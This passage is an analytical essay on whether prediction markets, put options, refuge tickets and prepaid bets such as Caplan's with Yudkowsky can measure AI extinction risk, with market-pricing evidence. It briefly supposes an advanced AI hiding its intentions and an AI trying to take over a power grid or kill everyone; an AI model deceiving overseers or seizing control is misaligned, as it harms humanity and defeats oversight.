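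A more serious version concerned a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. It assumed a 15% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) by the end of 2025 and a 20% chance that this would kill everyone, which gives a 3% risk of extinction. An invasion would cut off the chips and reduce that risk to 0.2%. That would raise the price of an invasion contract from 9 cents to about 9.3 cents, which is too little to trade on.

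The effect has to be small over a year. Under these assumptions, the gap between the price and the true probability is

P(extinction) × (P(E | extinction) − P(E | no extinction))

The difference in brackets cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed the chance of extinction before the contract pays. If that chance is 0.3%, the price of a $1 contract can be off by at most 0.3 cents for this reason. An error of that size would still be large for a contract that trades at half a cent.

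Over decades, the distortion can be substantial for people who think the danger is high. Suppose a trader puts the overall risk of extinction by 2040 at 30%, or 10% if governments agree to pause AI development, and gives such a pause a 20% chance. A contract that pays $1 if there is a pause is worth 0.90/0.70 times 20 cents to her, or nearly 26 cents. She would buy it at 23 cents, and someone who treated her purchase as a forecast would conclude that she thinks a pause is more likely than she does.

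Often even the direction of the correction is unclear. A law on AI safety might mean that governments are being careful, or that a dangerous race has already frightened them.

Extinction prevents winners from collecting only if it comes before the payout. For example, a contract could be on whether a president will trigger a weapon that takes three weeks to kill everyone. It would pay as soon as the president acted, so the winners would have three weeks to spend the money.

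### Selling before the end

Tyler Cowen's advice to buy puts assumes that worried people can sell them during a market panic before extinction. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he also suggests that they short some markets or buy investments that gain when prices swing widely, then send the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering in the years that remain. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish similarly suggest betting that real interest rates will rise, a bet that would pay as soon as enough other investors changed their minds.

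At a debate Cowen attended, many pessimists said that the end would come as a complete surprise because an advanced AI would hide its intentions. Cowen answers that they are then predicting that no further evidence or argument will persuade anyone, which he caricatures as "It will never get more persuasive than it is right now!" In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he asks why the pessimists are already so sure if the evidence to come will not convince other people.

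Cowen concedes that the pessimists' position is not strictly contradictory, and it is less strange than he suggests. An engineer might conclude from a dam's design that it could fail without cracking first. She would then have good reason to worry without expecting her neighbours to see a warning. But this reply applies only to sudden catastrophes, so anyone who thinks that serious accidents will probably come first still has to answer Cowen's argument.

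Whether resale works depends on what the pessimist buys. A YES contract on extinction by the end of 2040 is worth nothing on the last day, because it loses if people are alive and nobody can collect if they are not. A day earlier, it is worth only what someone might pay for it on the last day, which is also nothing. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier day, known as backward induction, gives a price of zero on every date, however worried people become.

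Disagreement among traders does not solve this problem, because even the trader most worried about extinction values the contract's final payout at zero. In Harrison and Kreps's example, investors paid extra for shares they hoped to resell, but those shares also paid real dividends. A trader might still pay a few cents for the contract if she hoped to resell it to someone who had not realized the payout was worthless. The price would then depend on how many such buyers she expected to find.

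Clara's broader contract pays in a survivable catastrophe, so it has some resale value. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a public warning, such as an AI system caught trying to take over a power grid. After a warning, the chance of survivable catastrophe is 30% and the chance of extinction is 20%. Without a warning, there is no catastrophe. The overall chances are then the same as before, 6% for survivable catastrophe and 4% for extinction.

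After a warning, traders with idle savings would pay 30/80, or 37.5 cents, for YES. If Clara plans to sell to them and spend the money at once, the contract is worth 20% of 37.5 cents to her today, or 7.5 cents. That closes a third of the gap between 6.25 cents and the true 10. But she gains this only because she has a use for the money before extinction and her buyer doesn't. If the buyer also wants to spend the money, he will pay only 30 cents, and the contract is worth 6 cents today, the same as if Clara had to hold it herself.

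### Puts and the length of the warning

Put options are more promising for Clara, because they can pay in full while everyone is alive. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if there is no catastrophe and $20 after a survivable one. Once the warning comes, investors with idle savings will value it at $70, its average value in the worlds where they survive. Investors who would rather spend their money will value it at $56. Either way, a put that lets Clara sell the share for $80 gains her at least $10.

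This depends on the warning also pointing to a survivable disaster. If the only danger were extinction, investors with idle savings would still value the share at $100, because they ignore the worlds in which they die. The price would fall only if enough people sold shares to spend the money while they could.

Cowen has a good answer to the objection that the world could end too fast for puts to pay off. If an investor who fears extinction buys puts out of savings and the world ends suddenly, she dies without having consumed any less, so the chance of sudden extinction doesn't count against buying them. For the same reason, it doesn't raise the amount she will pay for them. Even if many such investors bought heavily, the price of puts would reflect the chance of a market panic and leave out catastrophes that come without one.

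She needs enough warning for the market to fall, and then for her to sell her puts and use the money. In the example, 80% of warnings are false alarms or lead to disasters that people survive, so her puts keep at least 80% of their value even if money is useless to her just before extinction. If she thought that 90% of warnings would end in extinction, only 10% of the value would be safe, and the rest would depend on how long she had. Someone who can make good use of an extra $50,000 a year needs two years to benefit fully from a gain of $100,000. With six months' warning, she benefits from only a quarter of it. A donor could spend it faster, and someone who could use it to reduce the danger might value it more than usual.

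The wait before the warning is also a problem. Cowen is right that worriers do not need options lasting ten years, but if they buy shorter ones, they have to keep replacing them. If Clara expects a 20% chance of a panic in the next ten years, that is about 2.2% a year, so one-year puts break even for her only if they pay about 45 times their cost in a panic.

Many of the people Cowen is addressing also expect share prices to go up first. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy. They recommended Nvidia, and some favoured call options on index funds, which pay off if the market soars. They think AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and for an investor the first belief matters more. On Yglesias's account, worriers who buy shares instead of puts are investing consistently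 with their beliefs, and their purchases push share prices up.

### Tickets to a shelter

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different solution, trading something that people would want more as extinction approached. *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a shelter, perhaps in a mine, stocked with years of food and power. It would house forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. The amateurs' places would go to ticket holders, and anyone could buy a ticket for a given period years ahead and resell it.

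Some shelter tickets would be valid only if a stated event had just happened, such as a break in relations between the United States and Russia. Hanson would also sell tickets to an ordinary resort on the same terms. Both prices would rise with the chance of the event, but the price of a shelter ticket would also rise with the chance that a disaster would follow in which the shelter saved lives. Comparing the two prices would show how dangerous traders thought the event was.

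Extinction drops out of Clara's formula because a dollar would be worth nothing afterwards. In a disaster that threatened extinction, however, a ticket for a place in a shelter could be worth more than anything else its owner had. But the ticket would have to be honoured, and one reader objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets just when they became valuable. Ticket prices would also reflect only the disasters that a shelter might survive, and a shelter such as a mine populated with farmers may be little help against a hostile AI.

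### Insurance against a second Great Depression

No one has traded shelter tickets, but investors have traded insurance that pays only in an economic collapse. From 2004 banks offered it on the CDX, an index of default swaps on 125 large American companies. They divided the index into layers, called tranches, that each covered a different range of losses. If creditors recover 40% of what a failed company owes, each default costs the index about 0.5%. Insurance on the tranche covering losses from 7% to 10% then pays nothing until the 15th company fails. Insurance on the most senior tranche, which covers losses above 30%, pays nothing until half the companies have failed.

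Insurance on a senior tranche pays out in a depression, when a dollar is worth most, so it should cost much more than the average loss it covers. Coval and colleagues tested this with prices from September 2004 to September 2007. They used S&P 500 options to estimate what investors would pay for a dollar at each possible level of the stock market, and simulated how many companies would default at each level. By this measure, insurance on the 7–10% tranche should have cost more than three times as much as it did, and insurance on the 10–15% tranche four times as much.

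Coval and colleagues suggest that the sellers relied on credit ratings. A rating reflects how likely a loss is, but not how bad times will be when it comes. If that is right, the market underpriced protection against disaster even though the buyers could expect to live and collect. The result held for these two tranches even when the model excluded any five-year fall in the stock market of more than 60%. The exception was the most senior tranche in their data, which covered losses from 15% to 30%.

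*On the Relative Pricing of long Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt* (Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang, 2012) traced the gap mainly to how the earlier model was fitted to market prices. That model let companies fail only at the end of five years, and it matched only the price of five-year insurance on the index. A model of that kind prices one year of insurance on $10,000 at about $1, but the actual price was $14. To match short-term insurance prices, a model must let companies sometimes fail suddenly and on their own. Defaults then come earlier, and more of the total risk comes from isolated failures rather than from many companies failing together.

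This makes a large difference to the senior tranches. Before the crisis, insuring $10,000 of the 7–10% tranche cost an average of $28 a year. The model of Collin-Dufresne and colleagues gives $133 without sudden failures, but $26 when it includes them and a small chance of a market catastrophe. Seo and Wachter, whose model also explains tranche prices before and during the crisis, conclude that at least some of the supposed mispricing was not a market failure. So the tranches are weak evidence that investors underprice survivable disasters.

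Collin-Dufresne and colleagues modeled a catastrophe in which the stock market falls 87%. They chose its probability to make their model match the price of the most senior tranche, so they could not check whether that price was right. Option prices could not show how likely such a crash was either, because the puts that investors traded did not have low enough strike prices (the prices at which the holder may sell). Models with and without the catastrophe therefore fitted option prices almost equally well. Anyone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe from index puts faces the same difficulty.

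The tranches do show that resale can work. Seo and Wachter report that the cost of insuring against economic catastrophe rose more than a hundredfold between 2005 and September 2008. It was close to zero through most of 2006 and 2007, began to rise in late 2007, and rose sharply the following summer. In their model, the yearly chance of disaster rose from almost zero to 4%. Mass defaults never came and the insurance never paid out, but someone who bought it in 2006 could have sold it two years later for many times its cost.

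That was the kind of profit Cowen has in mind. It came with most of a year's warning, and the currency still worked. But the price had been close to zero until shortly before the panic, so anyone who checked it in 2006 would have seen almost no sign of danger. Perhaps that was the right price for a disaster that did not happen, but we can't tell from one episode.

Sellers who charged too little in 2006 and held on to the end kept their fees. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* argues that this is a bigger problem than collecting on bets, because people who overrate a catastrophe lose money year after year, while those who underrate it lose nothing until it happens. It suggests trading contracts on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, or a conventional war between nuclear powers. Near misses happen more than once and people survive them, so traders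 who underrate the risk would lose money too. Someone would still have to judge how many near misses there are for each catastrophe, and no market could check that number.

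## Bets that pay the pessimist in advance

A pessimist who could never collect on a YES contract can ask to be paid in advance. The optimist pays her now, and she pays back a larger sum later if the world survives. If it doesn't, she has had the use of the money and owes nothing.

The economist Garett Jones (Econlib, 2012) called this an "uninsurance policy" because the pessimist gets the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine. The optimist expects that outcome, so he sees the deal as an ordinary investment, and the pessimist only has to offer slightly more than the normal rate of return.

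### Caplan against Yudkowsky

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of hostile AI fanciful, sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless nonaligned AI (roughly, AI outside human control) has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

The terms Caplan published define the end of the world narrowly. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, or if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. If either man dies, his heirs take over the bet, but Yudkowsky's heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

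The optimist therefore wins even if there is a catastrophe, as long as humanity survives it. If AI killed 90% of humanity in 2029, Yudkowsky would still owe the $200, perhaps when he needed it most. An ordinary YES contract has the opposite weakness, since it can pay after a survivable disaster but is worthless after extinction.

Caplan gets back double the original sum after about 13 years, a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. He described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. He thought higher rates were highly unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

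For the pessimist, the value of the bet depends on the probability of extinction, p, and on how she compares money now with money in 2030. Suppose that, leaving extinction aside, she would trade them at a real interest rate of r. She gets $100 now and expects to repay $200 × (1 − p), so she breaks even when

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

| Pessimist's real interest rate | Value in 2030 of $100 now | Break-even probability |
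|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $200 | 0% |

If the pessimist's interest rate is 5.5%, the bet is worthwhile for her at any positive probability of extinction. We therefore can't infer her belief from the odds without knowing her interest rate, and even then we can infer only a lower bound. At 2%, she would accept whether she put the risk at 36% or 99%. An optimist with the same interest rate would expect to gain if he put the risk anywhere below 35%, provided he trusted her to pay.

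Yudkowsky's acceptance doesn't establish even that bound. In a comment on the announcement, he said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. The new bet was a humorous attempt to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world, and Yudkowsky warned that it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

Prepaid bets can also make people look more worried about extinction than they are. *Loans are bets on doom* groups extinction with a utopia so rich that nobody cares about money, because repayment wouldn't matter to the borrower in either case. With an interest rate of 2%, someone who expected a 10% chance of extinction and a 25% chance of such a utopia by 2030 would roughly break even on Yudkowsky's terms. Anyone who overlooked the utopia would infer from the bet that the extinction risk was 35%.

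### When an ordinary loan is better

In a comment on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought that without the public debate, the bet was just a loan.

If the bet is in effect a loan, the pessimist should compare it with other loans. Suppose a bank will lend her $100 until 2030 at 2% above inflation. If the world survives, she will owe the bank $129, instead of the $200 she would owe under the bet. If it doesn't, she will owe nothing either way. The bank loan is better whether she puts the risk at 1% or 99%. The break-even figures in the table compare the bet with doing nothing, so they apply only to someone who can't get a cheaper loan and has no savings to spend instead. Anyone else who takes the bet must have a reason other than the money.

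Yudkowsky had earlier proposed what he called the apocalypse bet, which also relied on payments made before the catastrophe. According to a comment on Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Robin Hanson objected that such a bet amounts to setting a long-term interest rate, and that the factors behind such a rate are hard to separate. Yudkowsky then gave up the idea.

### Whether the optimist gets paid

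The pessimist benefits from the advance only if she spends it before the catastrophe. Suppose Clara receives $100 and puts $200 of her savings in a locked account to guarantee repayment. She now has $100 less to spend than before the bet. If she expects the world to end, she would do better to refuse the bet and spend her savings.

If the pessimist sets nothing aside, the optimist has to trust her to repay the money. One reader in a discussion of Jones's proposal, *Betting on bad futures*, pointed out that believing in doom next year is evidence that a person can't be trusted with a loan. She has good reason to spend the money, and may have nothing left if the world survives.

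Jones suggests that $2 in 12 years should be plenty in return for $1 today if the pessimist offers collateral, and maybe $4 if she doesn't. Those are interest rates of about 6% and 12% a year. An optimist who asks for $4 instead of $2 is allowing for half of such borrowers not to pay. For a pessimist whose own interest rate is 6%, any chance of doom justifies the secured deal, but the unsecured one requires a chance of at least 50%.

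People with moderate fears can least afford this cost. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction over 13 years should pay only about 0.8 percentage points a year in extra interest, and an unsecured lender will usually want more than that to cover ordinary defaults. At 35%, she could pay about 3.4 points extra. So even if everyone made these bets purely for money, most takers would have extreme views. The scarcity of such bets is therefore very weak evidence of how many people put the risk at 5% or 10%.

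Collateral helps if the pessimist can keep using it. One objection to Jones's idea was that Clara could sell whatever she planned to pledge and spend the proceeds. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that a house is different because she can mortgage it, spend the money and live there until the end. Savings don't offer this advantage. She could also repay the debt from future wages, though bankruptcy might release her from it.

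Small stakes can also remove the need for security. Yudkowsky's reputation is surely worth more to him than $200, so Caplan can lend without collateral. But if Yudkowsky would pay to protect his reputation, he may also have bet for its sake, and then his acceptance is little evidence about the odds. Another of Caplan's readers mocked the idea of showing sincerity on the weightiest matters with sums that are trivial next to 13 years' income.

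A reader of Caplan's announcement reported making an even smaller bet with Yudkowsky in 2008, paying him $10 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, the reader breaks even on average if that outcome has a 1% chance. Yudkowsky keeps the $10 whether such an AI destroys the world or nobody ever builds one, so the bet doesn't isolate the risk of extinction either.

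### Greg Colbourn's bets

In 2024 Greg Colbourn, an investor and supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, made a much larger bet with Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, as he explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice in January 2028.

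Colbourn later bet Caplan on Yudkowsky's terms for a larger sum, as Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The repayment is again double the advance, but the shorter wait makes these two loans much more expensive than the one in 2017.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Repayment | Real interest rate | Break-even probability at 2% |
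|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in 2028 | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | 19% or more | 46–47% |

Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, so his concern was almost entirely whether Colbourn would pay. He expected that the money would have grown by about 20% after inflation if he had kept it in global shares. He therefore needed only 60% of the promised repayment, on average, to come out ahead, which left a 40% margin for default.

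The terms of Colbourn's bet fit his stated beliefs. In the discussion of the bet, he put the chance of extinction before repayment was due at about 50%. Leaving interest aside, he would receive €10,000 and repay €20,000 only if the world survived, or €10,000 on average, so he would expect to break even. But he also gave reasons for betting that didn't depend on those odds. He thought the money would do more than twice as much good at PauseAI in 2024 as in 2028, and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. He wrote that his main motive was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger.

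Several readers told Colbourn he could have found a better deal. One suggested borrowing the €10,000 elsewhere and repaying about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He said he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that rate might rise, and he could not make his point with a private loan. Another reader complained that betting for publicity makes bets a worse guide to what people believe. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's bet.

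Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, and several people volunteered to bet against him, one for a six-figure sum. The difficulty was guaranteeing that he would pay if he lost. He had heard that a contract using his house as collateral probably would not be enforceable. An escrow account would tie up his money and require a third party that both sides trusted. A smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and releases it automatically, would have to hold far more than the sum owed, in case the currency's price fell. So these bets were scarce partly because they were hard to arrange.

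Caplan offers a less charitable explanation. He has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they would borrow this way if they took their own view seriously. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who is nearly certain of extinction by 2030 and cares mostly about personal spending. It is much weaker against someone who puts the risk at 10%, because by their own estimate they would be left with heavy debts nine times out of ten.

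### What refuge tickets can measure

Hanson proposed selling tradable tickets to a shelter. The buyer pays in full and receives a place among the possible survivors, so no one has to trust a borrower. His 2007 chapter, *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, proposes the shelters but not the tickets. He added the ticket market in a later conference talk, and wrote on Overcoming Bias that the talk took the idea to "a new height of silliness".

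The chapter explains when a shelter would make a difference. In past wars, a war ten times as deadly was only about 2.6 times as rare, and Hanson extends this pattern to wars that could kill everyone. If people are all about equally vulnerable, a war strong enough to kill most of them will usually kill the rest, and he calculates that the chance of extinction is roughly one in a thousand a year. If people vary greatly in their ability to survive, the chance of a war that leaves fewer than a hundred alive, his assumed minimum for recovery, is only one in 500,000 a year.

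Shelters help if people vary in vulnerability, because a few dozen extra survivors might be enough to save humanity. If everyone is equally vulnerable, Hanson sees little point in preparing for survival and advises preventing the disaster. He calls the analysis very crude, and the numbers come from wars between humans. The distinction still matters for AI, because a shelter might save people from a virus that someone designed with an AI's help. An AI that controlled the world's factories and wanted no humans left could presumably break into the shelter.

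In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson explains in more detail how to interpret the prices. He cites a $2 million shelter that could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. The matching resort would be equally spartan, such as a cheap hotel near an airport. Interest rates, general wealth and the local economy should affect the prices of both kinds of ticket, so he measures danger by how many resort tickets someone must give up for one shelter ticket.

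Suppose a month at the resort costs $500, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that month in which a place in the shelter would save its holder's life. If buyers would value the place at $5 million in such a disaster, the protection is worth $500 in advance, so a shelter ticket costs $1,000, twice as much as a resort ticket. Now add a 1% chance that an AI kills everyone, inside the shelter and out. This raises the total risk about a hundredfold, but the protection is still worth about $500, so the ratio used to measure the risk stays at about two.

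The ratio isn't a probability either, since the price would be the same if the chance of being saved were 1 in 1,000 and buyers valued the place at $500,000. The ratio is more useful for comparisons. *Compare Refuge, Resort* suggests some tickets that are valid only if governments start a particular geoengineering programme, and others that are valid only if they don't. A lower ratio for the first kind would suggest that traders thought the programme made serious disasters less likely.

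Fox adds that ticket holders must have time to reach the shelter. Hanson's partial answer is to sell several tickets for each place, in order of priority, so that places would not stay empty if some holders arrived late. He also thinks prices would remain useful as long as there was a substantial chance that the staff would honour the tickets. Comparisons between policies would be distorted only if traders expected that chance to depend on the policy.

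### Profits that depend on disaster

Even if everyone honours the tickets, a deeper problem remains. In *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong argues that someone who judges the risk correctly makes money only if the disaster happens. With tickets, the conditions are narrower, because people without a place must also fare worse than those inside. These conditions are slightly too strict, since a holder could also sell her ticket at a profit after a scare, but she can't count on a scare.

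This problem remains even when the pessimist is paid in advance. She gets the money early, but she profits from the odds only if the world ends before she has to repay. Suppose the true risk of extinction is 2% a year, and optimists who think it is zero make a new one-year bet every year, collecting about 2% on top of ordinary interest. Assuming nobody defaults, there is a 67% chance that the world survives for 20 years and the optimists collect every time. If that happens, they will be richer and will seem to have been right that the risk was zero.

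Anyone who checks the results of these bets will find that the optimists won them all, whether the yearly risk was 2% or zero. Caplan's perfect betting record helped persuade Yudkowsky to bet with him, but if Caplan loses this bet, nobody will be alive to see it.

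## Long-dated contracts and locked-up money

Bryan Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky earns him 5.5% a year above inflation while he waits until 2030 to get his money back. People who buy NO contracts on a distant catastrophe also wait for their money, but until recently the biggest prediction markets paid them nothing for waiting. YES buyers wait just as long, but on an unlikely event they put up far less money. The wait therefore deters NO buyers more than YES buyers, which tends to push up the price of YES.

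Suppose YES costs 20 cents. If the true probability is 22%, someone who buys YES expects to get back 22 cents, a return of 10%. If the true probability is 18%, someone who buys NO for 80 cents expects to get back 82, a return of 2.5%. Over a week, both bets are attractive. But if the contract pays in two years, and a savings account would return 8% in that time, only the YES bet has a higher expected return than the account. Traders will therefore correct a price that is two cents too low, but not one that is two cents too high.

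### A ten-year contract on a 1% event

Suppose a YES contract pays $1 in ten years if there has been a disaster that leaves winners able to collect, and a NO contract pays $1 if there hasn't. Traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, so a dollar invested today grows to $1.48 in ten years, and a dollar due in ten years is worth about 68 cents now. Dan thinks the disaster has a 1% chance, so to him YES is worth 1% of 68 cents, or about 0.7 cents, and NO is worth 99%, or about 67 cents.

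Dan therefore buys YES only below 0.7 cents. He buys NO only below 67 cents, which requires YES to cost more than 33 cents. If YES costs between 0.7 and 33 cents, he may be sure the price is wrong, but he has no financial reason to correct it. The table shows how this range widens as the wait gets longer.

| Years until the contract pays | Dan buys YES if it costs less than | Dan buys NO if YES costs more than |
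|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 2 | 0.92 cents | 8.5 cents |
| 5 | 0.82 cents | 18.6 cents |
| 10 | 0.68 cents | 33.1 cents |
| 25 | 0.38 cents | 62.9 cents |

Dan will not bet at any price in the range, but that doesn't determine where the price will end up. It would reach 20 cents only if other people bid it up. If a few enthusiasts do, nobody who shares Dan's estimate and can earn 4% elsewhere gains by betting against them.

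Dan could plan to sell his NO contracts early, but this helps only a little. A NO contract bought at 95 cents can gain at most 5 cents, however long he holds it. Even if its price rose steadily, the contract could match a 4% annual return for only about 16 months.

### Two models of the effect

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, add a delay to Manski's model, in which each trader stakes the entire budget on one side. Traders in the new version want b dollars later for each dollar they give up now. At a price of p, a trader with belief q

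buys YES if q > b × p

buys NO if 1 − q > b × (1 − p)

Anyone whose belief falls between these limits stays out. Ten years at 4% makes b equal to 1.48, which gives Dan's figures.

If beliefs are evenly spread, delaying the payout doesn't change the price as long as some people still trade. At a low price, the limits exclude a wider range of NO buyers than of YES buyers, but each excluded NO buyer would have bought fewer contracts, because NO costs more than YES. The two effects cancel exactly. For example, suppose 100 traders have equal budgets and their estimates run evenly from 0% to 40%. Without a delay, all of them trade and YES costs about 29 cents. If the contract pays in eight years, only those above 39% still buy YES and only those below about 2% still buy NO. That leaves 8 of the 100 traders, and the price is still 29 cents. With a nine-year wait, nobody trades.

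Delay raises the price only if more traders have beliefs just below the price than just above it, because it then removes more demand for NO than for YES. This is common for unlikely events, where most estimates cluster near zero and a few are much higher. Page and Clemen prove that a small delay has this effect whenever beliefs form a single symmetric peak below 50%. In their simulated markets of 10,000 traders, with b set at 1.1 and 1.2, the distortion was largest near 0 and 100 cents and appeared with both cautious and risk-neutral traders.

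Antweiler had already studied the same problem in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), but his traders are cautious and give up a return on another investment, whereas Page and Clemen's may simply be impatient. In Maresca's account of the model, traders start to buy at the same beliefs as in Page and Clemen's, but the two models differ in how much they buy after that. Antweiler's traders buy more the further their belief is past the point where they start to buy, and less the more cautious they are.

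In Antweiler's model, when the price is low, NO buyers must disagree with the market much more than YES buyers to justify waiting for the payout. The price therefore has to rise above the average belief before enough people want NO. Maresca extended the model to traders who can also invest in shares, and calculated that a two-year contract on an event with a 5% chance would trade at 11.5 cents, about six points above the traders' average belief.

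### Evidence from past prices

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on more than 500,000 trades from Intrade, a real-money exchange. The trades came from 1,787 markets, nearly all of which ran for over a month. They sampled the same number of trades from each group of related markets so that a US presidential election with tens of thousands of trades would not dominate the sample. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets, events priced at 20 cents happened only 10.9% of the time. As they had predicted, the bias was stronger more than 100 days before the outcome than later.

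Maresca suggests that some of this apparent mispricing reflects real uncertainty about distant events. But uncertainty alone should not cause it, because traders who know very little can still set prices so that events priced at 20 cents happen 20% of the time. The more serious limitation is that the longest market in the sample ran for 649 days, much less than the period most questions about AI catastrophe cover.

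Recent data sets are far larger, but they do not reach much further ahead. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices were about right on average within an hour of the outcome, but more than a month ahead they were too close to 50 cents. At that range, a 70-cent contract had about a 75% chance of paying out, and the same correction gives a 5-cent contract about a 2% chance.

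Delay can't be the whole explanation, because Le's results vary so much by subject. Political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50 cents even in the final hour, when nobody had long to wait. Entertainment prices more than a month before resolution were, if anything, slightly too far from 50 cents. Le's main analysis leaves out prices below 5 cents and puts all trades more than a month before resolution into one group, so it is little help with a 1% event ten years away.

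A Princeton senior thesis, *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), found a similar bias across 188,509 Polymarket contracts, and the bias also grew with the time left until resolution. But contracts on the same event tend to win or lose together, and once this is accounted for, the bias is no longer statistically significant in two of the thesis's time bands. The thesis also covers many of the same contracts as Le, so it is only partly independent evidence.

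### Cheap contracts close to the deadline

Contracts on unlikely events can be overpriced even when they are days from closing. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts, using only prices from the last ten days before each market closed. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. Ten days' interest on a dollar at 4% a year is about a tenth of a cent, far too little to explain these losses.

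Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce this favourite-longshot bias with a model in which traders disagree and slightly overrate unlikely events. In their preferred version, the average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so people put an event with a 1% chance at 5.4% on average. Even a price that matched this belief exactly would be more than five times too high. The researchers fitted this rule to ordinary events, such as inflation figures and the weather, so it may not describe how people judge a disaster that has never happened.

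Kalshi's prices also moved in whole cents during the study period, with a minimum of 1 cent. Even a contract on a one-in-a-million event would have cost at least that much.

Traders who know about the bias may still find it hard to exploit. People who posted offers for contracts at 50 cents or more, and waited for someone to accept, earned an average of 2.6%. But returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33%, and half the contracts attracted less than about $9,000 in total. Bürgi and colleagues also suggest that many traders did not know about the bias, which seems to have weakened in 2025.

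### Measuring the cost of waiting

Contracts whose outcome is hardly in doubt can help separate the effect of delay on prices from other causes. In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and for months NO traded near 96 cents. A buyer at that price earned about 4.2% for tying up money for most of a year, roughly what a savings account might have paid. The price was therefore consistent with near certainty that Christ would not return, even though the YES price, read as a probability, implied a 4% chance that he would.

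Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, use this example to introduce a general formula:

price = probability × discount factor

The discount factor is the value today of a dollar that the exchange will pay later. In the market on Christ's return, a 100% probability of NO and a discount factor of 0.96 give a NO share its price of 96 cents.

The formula works for the likely side of a contract, but it can mislead anyone who applies it to the unlikely side. Dividing the 4-cent YES price by 0.96 gives 4.2%, when the probability should have come down to about zero. YES and NO prices have to sum to a dollar, so a discount on NO makes YES more expensive. If NO buyers set the price, then

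YES price = 1 − (1 − probability) × discount factor

With a 1% event and a discount factor of 0.676 for ten years, this gives Dan's upper limit of 33 cents.

To estimate the discount, Gebele and Matthes looked for Polymarket contracts on which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and did not later reverse sharply. They treated the highest prices for each length of time until payout as the prices of practically certain contracts. The gap between those prices and a dollar implied a discount of roughly 3% to 7% a year, depending on how strictly they chose the highest prices.

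Contracts priced at 90 cents or more also won more often than their prices implied, and this gap was larger for contracts that took longer to resolve. Correcting for traders' discount for waiting removed 48% to 88% of that increase. The correction worked at least as well when Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to others.

This is good evidence that delay lowers the price of a near-certain contract, but weaker evidence of how much, because any remaining doubt about the outcome also lowers the price, and the method attributes that effect to delay. The sample also excludes contracts that seemed certain and then reversed, so it cannot show how much traders should have allowed for surprises. More than 90% of the prices in the calibration tests came from the 180 days before payment.

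Some contracts show the cost of waiting for payment when the outcome is almost certain. One was on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Kostyantynivka by 31 August 2025. After the answer was clear but before the exchange formally settled the contract, holders of NO could sell for 99.9 cents or wait until later that morning for the full dollar. The extra tenth of a cent is a large annualized return for a wait of a few hours.

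### Interest on positions

If the exchange pays interest on contracts, Dan gives up less by waiting. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. Maresca reports that in February 2026 Kalshi paid 3.25% a year and Polymarket 4%. Polymarket pays interest only on selected long-dated contracts, and Kalshi's rate can change, so neither offers a fixed ten-year return on any contract. The brokerage Interactive Brokers also pays interest on its event contracts. Its rate is half a percentage point below the main US short-term interest rate, according to *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024).

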